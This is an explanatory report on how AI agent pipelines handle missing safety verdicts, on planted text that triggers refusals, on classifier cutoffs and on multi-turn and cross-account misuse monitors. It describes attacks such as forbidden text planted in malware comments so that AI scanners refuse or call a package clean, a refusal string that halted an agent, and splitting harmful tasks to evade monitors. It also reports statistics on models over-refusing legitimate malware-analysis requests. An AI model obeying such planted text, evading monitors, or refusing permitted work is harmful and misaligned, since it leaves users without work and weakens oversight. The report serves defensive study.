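The shop's agent could have an emergency set too. While the classifier is down, the agent might be able to send a standard message and pass the complaint to staff, but not issue a refund. The message should have fixed wording so that the agent can't send text an attacker planted.

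In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) describe a design that bases the response on risk. A separate evaluator scores each proposed action for safety and estimates how uncertain the score is. The system also tracks how well earlier audits have covered similar cases. If the score is too uncertain or the coverage is too poor, the host treats the verdict as missing, blocks the action and requests an audit, even if the score arrived on time and looks safe.

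If the evaluator takes too long, the host blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible ones, and opens a priority audit. It may let lower-risk actions through, but must log them and send them for review. After repeated timeouts, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a degraded mode so that one slow check doesn't hold up everything else.

For the shop, looking up a parcel would usually be low-risk and paying a refund high-risk, so during an outage customers could still track their parcels, but refunds would wait. The shop has to classify actions by what they do rather than how the agent describes them, since an agent under an attacker's influence might describe a payment as a routine update. AuthGuard-R calculates risk from the standard form of the action, so the model can't lower the result by changing the description.

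Many small actions can also add up. If refunds under $20 counted as low-risk, someone who made the classifier time out 500 times could collect almost $10,000 before anyone reviewed the log. A circuit breaker that trips after five timeouts would cut the loss to less than $100, if the degraded mode stops all refunds. But the same person could trip the breaker on purpose to stop refunds for everyone. The shop can reduce this risk by counting timeouts separately for each customer, and keep a higher limit across all customers for real outages.

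| Policy | What happens without a verdict | What an attacker gains by causing timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The host runs the action | Actions without review |
| Fail closed | The host blocks the action | An agent that can't work |
| AuthGuard-R | The gate blocks ordinary actions, but a few emergency actions remain available | A robot that stops or leaves its task |
| The Alignment Flywheel | The host blocks high-risk actions and may run lower-risk ones with logging and later review | Some low-risk actions without prior review, or a system in degraded mode |

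The published results give little evidence about which of the mixed policies works better. In 240 attack trials with two language models, the models proposed 109 unauthorized actions, and AuthGuard-R's gate rejected all of them. The attacks did not include a slow or crashed gate. Malomgré and Simoens tested their design on 15 invented messages to a medical assistant. At first the system allowed six replies and sent nine for review. After two updates it allowed nine, blocked six and sent none for review, which suggests that operators can resolve many uncertain cases over time. Malomgré and Simoens say delays and adaptive attackers need further study.

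### Making the policy work in practice

Failing closed is useful only if the software still does it when something breaks. Ishikawa reports that until July 2026, Claude Code could let an action through despite a hook's signal to block it if the rest of the hook's output was in the wrong format. The program running a hook should treat an unreadable verdict as a missing one, and it should follow a clear signal to block even if the explanation is garbled.

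Some protections fail open, meaning the agent keeps running without them, unless the operator changes a setting. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. In March 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. In April, it added another that prevents Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the organization's latest central settings. Programmers at a company that turns these settings on will probably lose access to Claude Code during some outages.

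Chepuri and Srivastava recommend sending every motor command through the gate, so the robot can't carry out the model's raw output if the gate crashes. The shop could do the same by giving the key for its payment service only to the program that checks refunds. If that program stopped, the agent couldn't send money. The program would need especially good protection, since anyone who took control of it could issue refunds without the agent.

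The host can also postpone the decision. Since April 2026, a hook in Anthropic's coding agent has been able to pause an unattended session just before a tool call. When the session resumes, the hook evaluates the call again. The shop could queue refunds this way until its classifier recovered. Customers would wait longer but wouldn't have to file their complaints again. The host would need to recheck each order before paying, because an employee might already have issued the refund.

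## Refusal triggers used to stop an agent

A refusal, like a slow safety check, can leave the host without a verdict even when every part of the system works as designed. AI companies train models and set up safety checks to stop answering when a request looks dangerous. The condition that makes them stop is called a refusal trigger. Anyone who can get text into an agent's input can try to set off the trigger on purpose, much as a stranger can lock someone's account by entering wrong passwords.

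### Refusals by the model and by a classifier

Some refusals come from the model itself, which its developer has trained to answer certain requests with an apology or a warning in ordinary text. Others come from a separate classifier that checks the model's input and output. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains that such a classifier cuts off the model's answer and replaces it with a refusal. The model may have been halfway through a correct answer.

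The two can look the same in a chat window, but software receives them differently. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, distinguishes three cases:

| What happened | What the application receives |
|---|---|
| The model declined | Ordinary text |
| A classifier stopped the answer | A successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, plus the policy category and a short explanation |
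| The input failed a validation check | An error code |

A classifier refusal arrives as a successful response, so a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice it. In a batch of requests, Anthropic lists the refused ones among those that succeeded. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can end with the same stated reason as a normal one, so the application also has to check a second field.

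According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its Fable and Opus models and its newest Sonnet and Haiku models have these classifiers. Anthropic also warns Fable users that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore block the user's request.

For a short time after releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic used a safeguard that passed some requests about developing advanced AI to a weaker model, without telling users. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the switch visible and give developers a reason for each refusal.

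### When no answer counts as nothing found

When a chat model refuses an honest user by mistake, the user gets no answer but can see what happened and rephrase the question. In an automated pipeline, a program turns the reply into an action, often with nobody reading it.

Suppose the shop has a model examine each receipt for forgery, and the host pays the refund unless the reply contains the word "forged". A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the shop pays. The check fails open, although the programmer may never have considered what should happen after a refusal. If the host paid only when the reply contained the word "genuine", the same refusal would hold up the payment.

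Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that users could force refusals in their own sessions to avoid an automated compliance check. Olejnik, a security researcher, describes a similar risk in software that assesses documents in several stages. If something in the document ends the model call early, the later checks never run.

### Malware that carried forbidden text

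In June 2026, security companies found malware containing text that seemed meant to cause this failure. It belonged to the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which spread through code packages that programmers download from public registries. The worms steal passwords and access keys, and many versions use them to publish infected copies of other packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* traces the family back to September 2025. A group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code in May 2026, so it is hard to tell who made the later versions.

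One of those versions, Hades, spread through PyPI, Python's main package registry. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 60 infected releases of 37 PyPI packages in the wider campaign. Several of the packages were genuine tools for biological research.

Many development teams have a language model examine a suspicious package before they install it. Models can often recognize disguised code that simple rules miss. The main Hades file began with a long comment, followed by the malicious code. A computer skips comments when it runs code, but a model reads them. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes the comment as text about nuclear and biological weapons.

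Researchers disagreed about what the text was for. SC Media reported that Socket's researchers thought it was probably meant to provoke a refusal, and Cohen, of the security company JFrog, reached the same conclusion. StepSecurity described instructions to declare the package clean. In an earlier article, JFrog (2026) described an attempt to override the safety rules of coding assistants, and named four packages that carried it. The companies may have examined different versions. The text could also have had more than one purpose, since Socket found both fake instructions and forbidden content in the comment.

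Whatever the purpose, Cohen tested the effect by giving one infected file to several AI products in the ways people normally use them.

| Product and mode | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in the chatbot, over the API and in Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini, over the API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Found the malware and the planted text |

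The difference came mostly from the safeguards, not the models' ability to recognize malware. Gemini's chatbot found the malware, but a safeguard blocked the response over the API. In some blocked sessions, Cohen saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code before a refusal replaced the analysis.

Cohen cautions that the results reflect particular settings in June 2026 and will change as vendors adjust their safeguards. A test of a single file also can't show how often a scanner would refuse. Two months earlier, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had reported that inactive text in code, including text about weapons, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which dismissed it as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. The wording, the model and the safeguards may all have differed from those in Cohen's test, so the two results don't contradict each other. But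 they suggest that a scanner could pass this test one month and fail it the next.

Socket stresses that the planted text did not stop static detection, which checks a file for known patterns without running it or asking a model about it. Cohen lists several warning signs that could be found without AI. One infected package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and have no reason to run a program during installation, but it ran one.

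It is unclear whether any company installed Hades because its scanner refused. Socket published an analysis in which its AI scanner correctly flagged one of the packages, but that package did not include the file with the planted text, so the result does not show how the scanner would have handled a refusal.

### The test string in Anthropic's API

Until May 2026, an outsider could stop a Claude model without text about weapons by putting a string of characters from Anthropic's public documentation in its input. The API returned a refusal whenever the string appeared.

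The string had a legitimate use in testing. Since the Claude 4 models, a classifier has been able to stop an answer midway, which at first left an application with half a sentence and no explanation. Developers needed to check that their software could handle this, and the string let them trigger a refusal every time without writing a request that really broke the rules.

The string also worked in text from strangers. An application that included web pages, support tickets or error logs in its requests could stop whenever one of them contained the string. The software developer who writes as Aphyr put it on every page of a blog, hoping to reduce spam from language models. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused.

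In March 2026, the refusal-trigger string stopped an AI agent that had been writing Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged the agent's work because Wikipedia bans new articles written by AI, and that an editor then used the string on the agent. The editor was trying to enforce the site's rules, but an attacker could stop a permitted agent the same way.

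The agent later published its own account, *The Refusal String Attack*, under the name clawtom (2026). The editor had put the string on the agent's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages. A scheduled program fetched that page regularly, and each time the session ended without an error message. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the first attempted repair was to remove its Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing.

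They kept failing because the string was already in the saved history, which the model rereads on every call, so one copy can cause a refusal every time, even if the agent never visits the page again. The agent's operator fixed this by clearing the history and adding code that replaced the string before it reached the model.

The damage also depends on how an application stores conversations. A customer who submits the string blocks only their own conversation if the shop keeps a separate history for each customer, but a single message could stop the agent for everyone if all customers share one history.

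Frichette reports that as of May 2026, Anthropic had changed the API so the string no longer causes a refusal. This removed the easiest way to stop Claude, but Cohen's test a month later showed that planted text could still set off the ordinary classifiers. A safer test feature would use a request setting that only the developer can change, so text on a web page couldn't trigger it.

### Earlier research on false positives

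Researchers had studied deliberately triggered refusals since 2024, when the first version of *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* appeared. In that paper, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) considered an attacker who could alter the software on a victim's computer, for example through a security flaw or by persuading the victim to install a malicious template. The altered software added a short text to each of the victim's requests, which made the safeguard block harmless questions.

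The attack worked best when the attacker could study a copy of the safeguard. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of harmless requests. Without access to the model's internals, the attack succeeded on fewer than 16% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

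Zhang, Xiong and Mao also tried two existing defences. Both reduced the attack's success but made the safeguard too unreliable for normal use, because it then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

The setting now looks rather demanding, because an attacker who can alter the victim's software can often do worse than cause refusals. Later attacks needed less access. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) showed that an attacker could cause refusals just by planting documents in a collection that a system searches for text to give a model. *From Shield to Target* (June 2026), described earlier, kept the safety check itself busy with text in the material that an agent fetched.

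An attacker may not need a refusal. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined planted documents that lead a model to answer evasively. The model may list conflicting views, add so many conditions that no clear answer remains, or ask for clarification. No classifier has acted, so the application receives a normal response with no refusal to detect.

### Whether safeguards or pipelines are to blame

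Some researchers conclude from these failures that safeguards are too sensitive. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 34.3% of those for malware analysis.

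The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without such an explanation. Removing the explanations from those requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. An operator who tells a security agent that it has permission to analyse malware may therefore get more refusals.

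These figures probably overstate the problem with current systems. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and counted vague advice as a refusal. They also identified refusals by searching the replies for typical phrases, so the results mostly concern the models' own answers and are weaker evidence about the separate classifiers that blocked Cohen's file. There is little more recent evidence. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be lower.

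Others blame the software around the model. Frichette describes the test string as a risk in how applications handle untrusted text, not a flaw in Claude. Zscaler warns that any pipeline that treats a refusal as a clean result has a blind spot.

The second view is partly right about the test string. Anthropic designed the string to cause a refusal every time, so a less sensitive classifier would not have helped, while an application that detected the refusal and cleared its history could have recovered. But Anthropic also chose to let ordinary text trigger the test, and its change ended the problem for every application at once.

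Hades is harder to assign to one side. The planted text resembled content that the safeguards are supposed to stop, so a classifier that judged the text alone had good reason to block it. But the user only wanted to know whether the file was malicious, and answering would not have helped anyone build a weapon. Some products completed the analysis, so a useful answer was possible. Those products may have better safeguards or weaker ones, and finding out would require testing whether they also refuse real requests for dangerous information.

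Even with an oversensitive classifier, the malware gets through only if the pipeline counts the refusal as a pass. Correcting how the pipeline handles refusals is therefore more urgent for security than making the classifier less sensitive, and a company can do it without waiting for the AI vendor. But a more sensitive classifier produces more refusals to review. If a company scans 10,000 packages a day and someone spends ten minutes on each refusal, a refusal rate of 1% means about 17 hours of work a day, and a rate of 12% means 200 hours. At the higher rate, the staff would probably start approving packages without looking at them.

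A less sensitive classifier would reduce this work but let more dangerous requests through. Better handling of refusals doesn't have that drawback, although it can't complete the task the model refused. Campbell and colleagues note that a person can rephrase a refused question during an attack, while an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. In that case, defenders would need fewer refusals as well as better handling.

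### Handling a refusal safely

A scanner needs a third result, besides clean and malicious, for cases where it reaches no verdict. Zscaler's advice is to "treat absence of verdict as a signal, not a pass". The host can require the model to state its verdict in a fixed format, and the host can then release a package only if that verdict is clean. It would hold the package after a classifier refusal, an apology from the model or an evasive answer, without having to detect each of these separately.

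The package should then go to a different kind of check, such as static analysis, a sandbox or human review, as Cohen suggests. A second language model can help, but the same text may stop it too. Cohen adds that text written to manipulate a scanner is a reason for suspicion, since ordinary software rarely contains it.

Cohen and Zscaler recommend isolating untrusted text from the model's instructions, for example by marking it as material to analyse. This makes the model less likely to obey a planted order to call the package clean. It may do little to prevent a refusal, because a classifier that reviews everything the model reads will also review the marked text.

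A host can limit the damage by giving each file to the model in a separate call, so that a refusal on one file doesn't stop the others from getting a verdict. The agent clawtom recommends a similar separation between the process that fetches a web page and the one that reasons about it. Clawtom's operator filtered out the known text, which works for a fixed test string but not for forbidden content in general, because a writer can phrase that in countless ways.

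After a refusal, the host also has to repair the conversation history. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the part that caused the refusal, or to clear the whole conversation. Clearing everything is simpler, but the agent loses the results of its earlier work. Deleting only the last tool result keeps more of that work, but it only fixes the problem if that result caused the refusal. The host should record where the text that caused the refusal came from, or the agent may fetch the same page again and stop a second time.

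Anthropic's preferred remedy is often a fallback model, which receives the request after the first model refuses it. When Fable blocks a biology request, for instance, Anthropic may pass it to Opus 5. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API have to set it up. The June 2026 version of *Refusals and fallback* listed three ways to do so: developers could have Anthropic's servers retry the request, have their copy of Anthropic's software kit retry it, or write the retry code themselves.

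Falling back to another model does not always work. When Anthropic blocks an attempt to extract a model's hidden reasoning, it does not pass the request to another model. If a developer has set up a chain of fallback models, a final refusal means that every model in it refused, according to Anthropic. The host still needs a rule for what to do when that happens.

The fallback model may also do worse work than the first, or be easier to hijack. Someone who plants forbidden text could then push an agent onto a weaker model without stopping it. An operator can watch for this by recording which model produced each answer. Inspect, a tool for testing AI models, already does so, according to the UK AI Security Institute's guide *Fallbacks*. Inspect's automatic fallback doesn't work for batches or on some third-party cloud platforms, so a developer who moves a working scanner to one of those platforms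 could lose it.

Refusals can also cost money. In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before the model produced any output. By September, it was charging for some of these, including requests blocked by its biology classifier, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At $3 per million input tokens, a blocked file of 50,000 tokens would cost 15 cents, plus the cost of the fallback model's answer. If a scanner automatically retries the same request, the charge could recur many times, so the host should cap the retries.

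Retrying is riskier once an agent has acted, because a fallback model that restarts the task could repeat a refund. For one type of security-related refusal, OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, retries on another model only if its records show that this won't repeat a tool action or a message. The shop could apply the same rule and send all other cases to staff, who can check whether the refund has already gone out.

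## Confidence cutoffs and reporting thresholds

When a separate classifier causes a refusal, it has usually compared a score with a cutoff. A common way to choose the cutoff is to weigh the harm of blocking an honest person against the harm of missing an attack. This works well as long as nobody changes their messages in response.

### Choosing a cutoff from costs

The general rule, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it, is to pick the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

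p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs the shop $1 of staff time and a missed attack costs $99, the shop should block any message whose probability of being an attack is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. That includes a message that is 98% likely to be honest, because blocking 100 such messages costs about $98 in false alarms, and letting them all through costs about $198 in attacks.

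The formula works only with real probabilities, but many classifiers produce scores that only rank messages by suspicion. If the shop's 0.8 were a probability, it would be the right cutoff only if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss. An operator can check what a score of 0.8 means by finding what share of past messages with scores near 0.8 were attacks.

The shop can also compare the costs directly. In the earlier example, a cutoff of 0.8 blocked 99 honest messages a month and missed 20 attacks, while a cutoff of 0.6 blocked 495 and missed 5. If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $99, the errors cost $2,079 a month at 0.8 and $990 at 0.6. The lower cutoff adds 396 false alarms and prevents 15 misses, so it is worth using if a miss costs more than about 26 times as much as a false alarm.

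Whether to block a message also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks rose from 1% to 10% of the shop's messages, a message that previously had a 0.1% chance of being an attack would have about a 1.1% chance, and the shop should start blocking it even though its wording is the same.

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards against requests about weapons, reports that in a test on chemistry-related queries, the Claude model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. A chemist would therefore notice the classifiers more than most people do.

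### When people react to the cutoff

Attackers react to defenses, but the cost rule assumes they don't. Suppose the shop lowers its cutoff to 0.6 and attackers reword their messages until it misses 20 a month again. The shop still has its 495 false alarms, and its monthly cost is now $2,475, more than before the change.

*Adversarial Classification*, a 2004 paper by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods shared this blind spot. They assumed that the data did not depend on what the data miner did, although spammers and fraudsters were changing theirs in response. A classifier could therefore get much worse soon after release, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding it by hand. Dalvi and colleagues instead treated classification as a game and built a classifier that was optimal against the adversary's best response. In their spam experiments,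 it did far better than one trained the standard way.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume, as work from a year earlier had, that an adversary knows everything about the classifier. They studied how much an adversary could learn from outside and showed that, for a simple family of classifiers, this was enough to evade them efficiently. Researchers have since shown that repeated queries can also reveal the cutoffs of AI safety classifiers. Adding noise to a cutoff can make it harder to locate, but a message that scores well below it will still pass.

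### The $10,000 cash report

For decades, US banks have had to report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The threshold is public, so someone who wants to avoid the report might split $45,000 into five deposits of $9,000, a practice bankers call structuring.

The law makes the reporting threshold public. It requires a bank to add up cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same business day, so five deposits of $9,000 in a day count as $45,000. It also makes splitting deposits to avoid the report an offence, even when the money is legal. The offence covers deposits spread over several days, which a daily total would miss.

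But a restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash every day makes the same deposits as someone who is structuring, so the bank has to infer the reason for them. The shop could easily stop the repeated $90 claims from the first section by sending customers to a member of staff once their total refunds within 90 days pass $100. It could also state in its refund terms that splitting a claim to avoid review is a reason to reject it. But like the bank, it would still have to work out whether a customer with three $90 claims was cheating or had bought three faulty kettles.

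Inflation has also made the reporting rule stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, when it was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money. In a June letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) said it was "deeply disappointed" that FinCEN had left the thresholds out of a proposed rule. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might still raise them. A Senate bill would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (*Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A House bill that would also update the thresholds, *H. R. 1799* (2026), came out of committee in March.

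FinCEN has set a lower reporting threshold near the Mexican border. Some businesses that exchange or transfer money in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, as Blankenship (2026) explains in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. This leaves much less room to avoid reports by keeping transactions small, but it also produces reports about many people who are just sending money to their families.

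### Detectors with memory

Engineers who protect waterworks and factories have a similar problem with sensors. A detector predicts each reading, such as the water level in a tank, and compares the prediction with what the sensor reports. Small differences are normal, so an attacker who controls the sensor can hide false readings by keeping them close to the predictions.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares two kinds of detector. One is a stateless test, which checks each reading alone and raises an alarm if the deviation reaches a threshold τ. An attacker can keep each deviation just below τ, so the total deviation over n steps can approach nτ.

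A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. At each step it adds the deviation d, subtracts a fixed allowance δ, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + d − δ)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a level h. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in S, and the floor of zero prevents an attacker from using past good behaviour to offset later bad behaviour.

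An attacker can cause a total deviation of at most h + nδ over n steps without setting off the alarm. After n steps, S is at least the sum of the deviations minus nδ, because resetting S to zero can only increase it. S is also at most h if the alarm hasn't sounded.

With τ = 5, δ = 1, h = 10 and n = 100, the stateless test permits a total deviation of up to 500 over the 100 steps, while the cumulative sum permits 10 + 100 × 1 = 110. The cumulative sum allows a larger single jump, because a deviation of 11 on the first step brings S only to 10, which does not exceed h. An operator can run both tests to limit each step to 5 and the total to 110.

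A cumulative sum doesn't stop a very patient attacker, even though it takes earlier steps into account. Over 10,000 steps it permits a total of 10,010, or about δ per step. The operator can't set δ to zero, because normal noise would then eventually set off the alarm.

Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. Their attacker knew the detector and its thresholds, and tried to make a tank overflow without triggering an alarm. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. With the cumulative sum, a setting that averaged 170 minutes between false alarms prevented any spill. That average comes from only eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms.

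Urbina and colleagues also argued for a different way to score detectors. They measured how much damage an undetected attacker could do per minute and how long the operator could expect to wait between false alarms. The detection rate can't show which detector is better, because an attacker who always adapts to the threshold is never detected and the rate is 0% for every detector.

The shop could use a cumulative sum for refunds, with an allowance of $10 a month and an alarm level of $100. If a customer claimed $90 every month, the sum would reach $80 in the first month and $160 in the second, when the host would call in a person. Under the $100 rule alone, the same customer could collect $1,080 in a year. With the cumulative sum, the most anyone could collect in a year without review would be $100 + 12 × $10 = $220. If an honest customer returned one $90 coat, the sum would return to zero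 eight months later, but a customer who returned two in the same month would have to wait for a review.

### Judging whole conversations

A person can also spread a harmful request over many messages, none of which scores above the cutoff. *SafeDream* (2026) addresses this with a cumulative sum. It converts each message's risk score r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

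Suppose harmless messages typically score 0.05, which is −2.94 in log-odds, and someone sends a series of messages that each score 0.2, or −1.39. Each message adds the difference, about 1.56, to the total. With an alarm level of 6, the detector would flag the conversation at the fourth message, while a fixed cutoff of 0.8 would never flag it.

A cumulative sum works only if the individual scores are at least slightly high. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested one on conversations in which people had got open models to produce forbidden content, and it caught only 12.1% of them. Splitting a request across messages can make each one look harmless, which keeps the total low.

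Averaging the scores doesn't help either. As *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) explains, an average can never exceed the highest single score, so twenty mildly suspicious messages score no higher than one. The paper's formula adds the highest score, the persistence of suspicious messages and the variety of warning signs. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. The two sets came from different collections, so some of that success may reflect other differences between them.

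A classifier can avoid the problem of weak individual scores by reading the messages together. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that flags a conversation if any message in it scores too high. When the detector scored each message alone, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. Having it also read the user's earlier messages lowered those rates to 22.0% and 4.2%. Moving a cutoff can't reduce both errors at once. But 22.0% is still far too many harmless conversations for most services to block.

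Anthropic has made a similar change to its own safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that checks the model's output within the full conversation, with its cutoff set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats. People hired to attack the system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous version. The rate fell by about half, but even with no improvement, testers would find two or fewer in that many queries about one time in five.

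Detection also depends on what the classifier looks for in the conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. Some contained a harmful task that the user had split into harmless-looking requests, and others contained a prompt injection in a tool result. It also recorded whether the first flag came on time, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the harm. The table shows results for one monitoring model, with at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged.

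| What the monitor read and judged | Split requests: caught / on time | Prompt injection: caught / on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% / 33% | 82% / 62% |
| The whole conversation, judged by the overall purpose of the tasks | 96% / 17% | No setting met the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation, judged by the agent's current action | 94% / 43% | 99.7% / 95% |

When the monitor read the whole conversation, it caught many more split requests, but most of its flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A host that stopped the agent at every early flag would interrupt work before there was good evidence against anyone. Judging by overall purpose failed on prompt injection, where the monitor couldn't tell hijacked agents from those that had ignored the planted instructions. Both kinds of transcript contain the same malicious text and differ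 only in the agent's actions.

With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which it immediately refused a harmful request, even though no harm had occurred. Pramod and colleagues warn that their results don't measure how well the monitors would resist someone trying to evade them.

A cutoff that suits one set of conversations can fail completely on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a cutoff chosen on one dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from elsewhere. With cutoffs chosen on different data, the same detector flagged none of about 1,000 harmless conversations. Another detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0%, depending on the version of the data used to set its cutoff. An operator who installs someone else's classifier should reset the cutoff using a sample of its own traffic.

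### Judging users and groups of accounts

Unless a service tracks users across conversations, each new conversation starts with no record of the user's earlier requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first tried a classifier that took a user's latest requests as input. It worked when many of those requests were harmful, but a run of harmless ones could push the earlier evidence out of the classifier's input.

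Keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, made one model better at telling harmful users from harmless ones. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller model trained for the job improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Users who mixed in many harmless requests still caused a large increase in false alarms. The defence also needs each user to have a stable identity, because people who open many accounts, as some do to stay under rate limits, start each one with an empty record.

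*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) lists the potentially harmful components that a model has produced for each user, and flags the user when the list covers enough of a known kind of attack. Repeats and harmless sessions add nothing to the list, so they can't dilute it. Across 336 test scenarios, judging each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, while adding up the components caught 75.0%. A version of the method that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. Experts have to list the components of each kind of attack in advance, so the detector will miss kinds that nobody has described.

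About 95% of the users that Magnet flagged were attackers, but so were about half of all the users in the test. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 3.5% of harmless users. On a service with 100,000 users, 100 of them attackers, the same detector would catch 75 attackers and flag about 3,500 honest users. A flag with that error rate could justify a closer look, but suspending every flagged user would seriously harm the service.

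Some attackers split a task across accounts as well as sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split their work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Their own monitor tries to do this during the attack. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and software groups it with similar ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the current request.

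With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks while wrongly blocking requests in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75.0%, with a false positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and both monitors at a false positive rate of 1.47%, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%. Attacks are probably much rarer than that on a large public service, so this monitor's advantage there could be smaller.

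Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, and the team used the weaknesses they found to improve the design. One weakness affected honest users, because ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, since people tend to reuse them across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

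### The costs of aggregation

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says a company could look for misuse in a single prompt, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. It lists privacy, cost and the inconvenience of identity checks as reasons to use only some of these.

Like an agent that rereads its history, a classifier that rereads the whole conversation after every message has more to read each time. Over 20 messages of equal length, it reads about ten times as much text as a classifier that reads each message once. A company can reduce this by having the classifier read the history only when a lightweight first check finds something suspicious. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor works this way and noticeably delays only about 1% of requests, though some of those may come from honest users.

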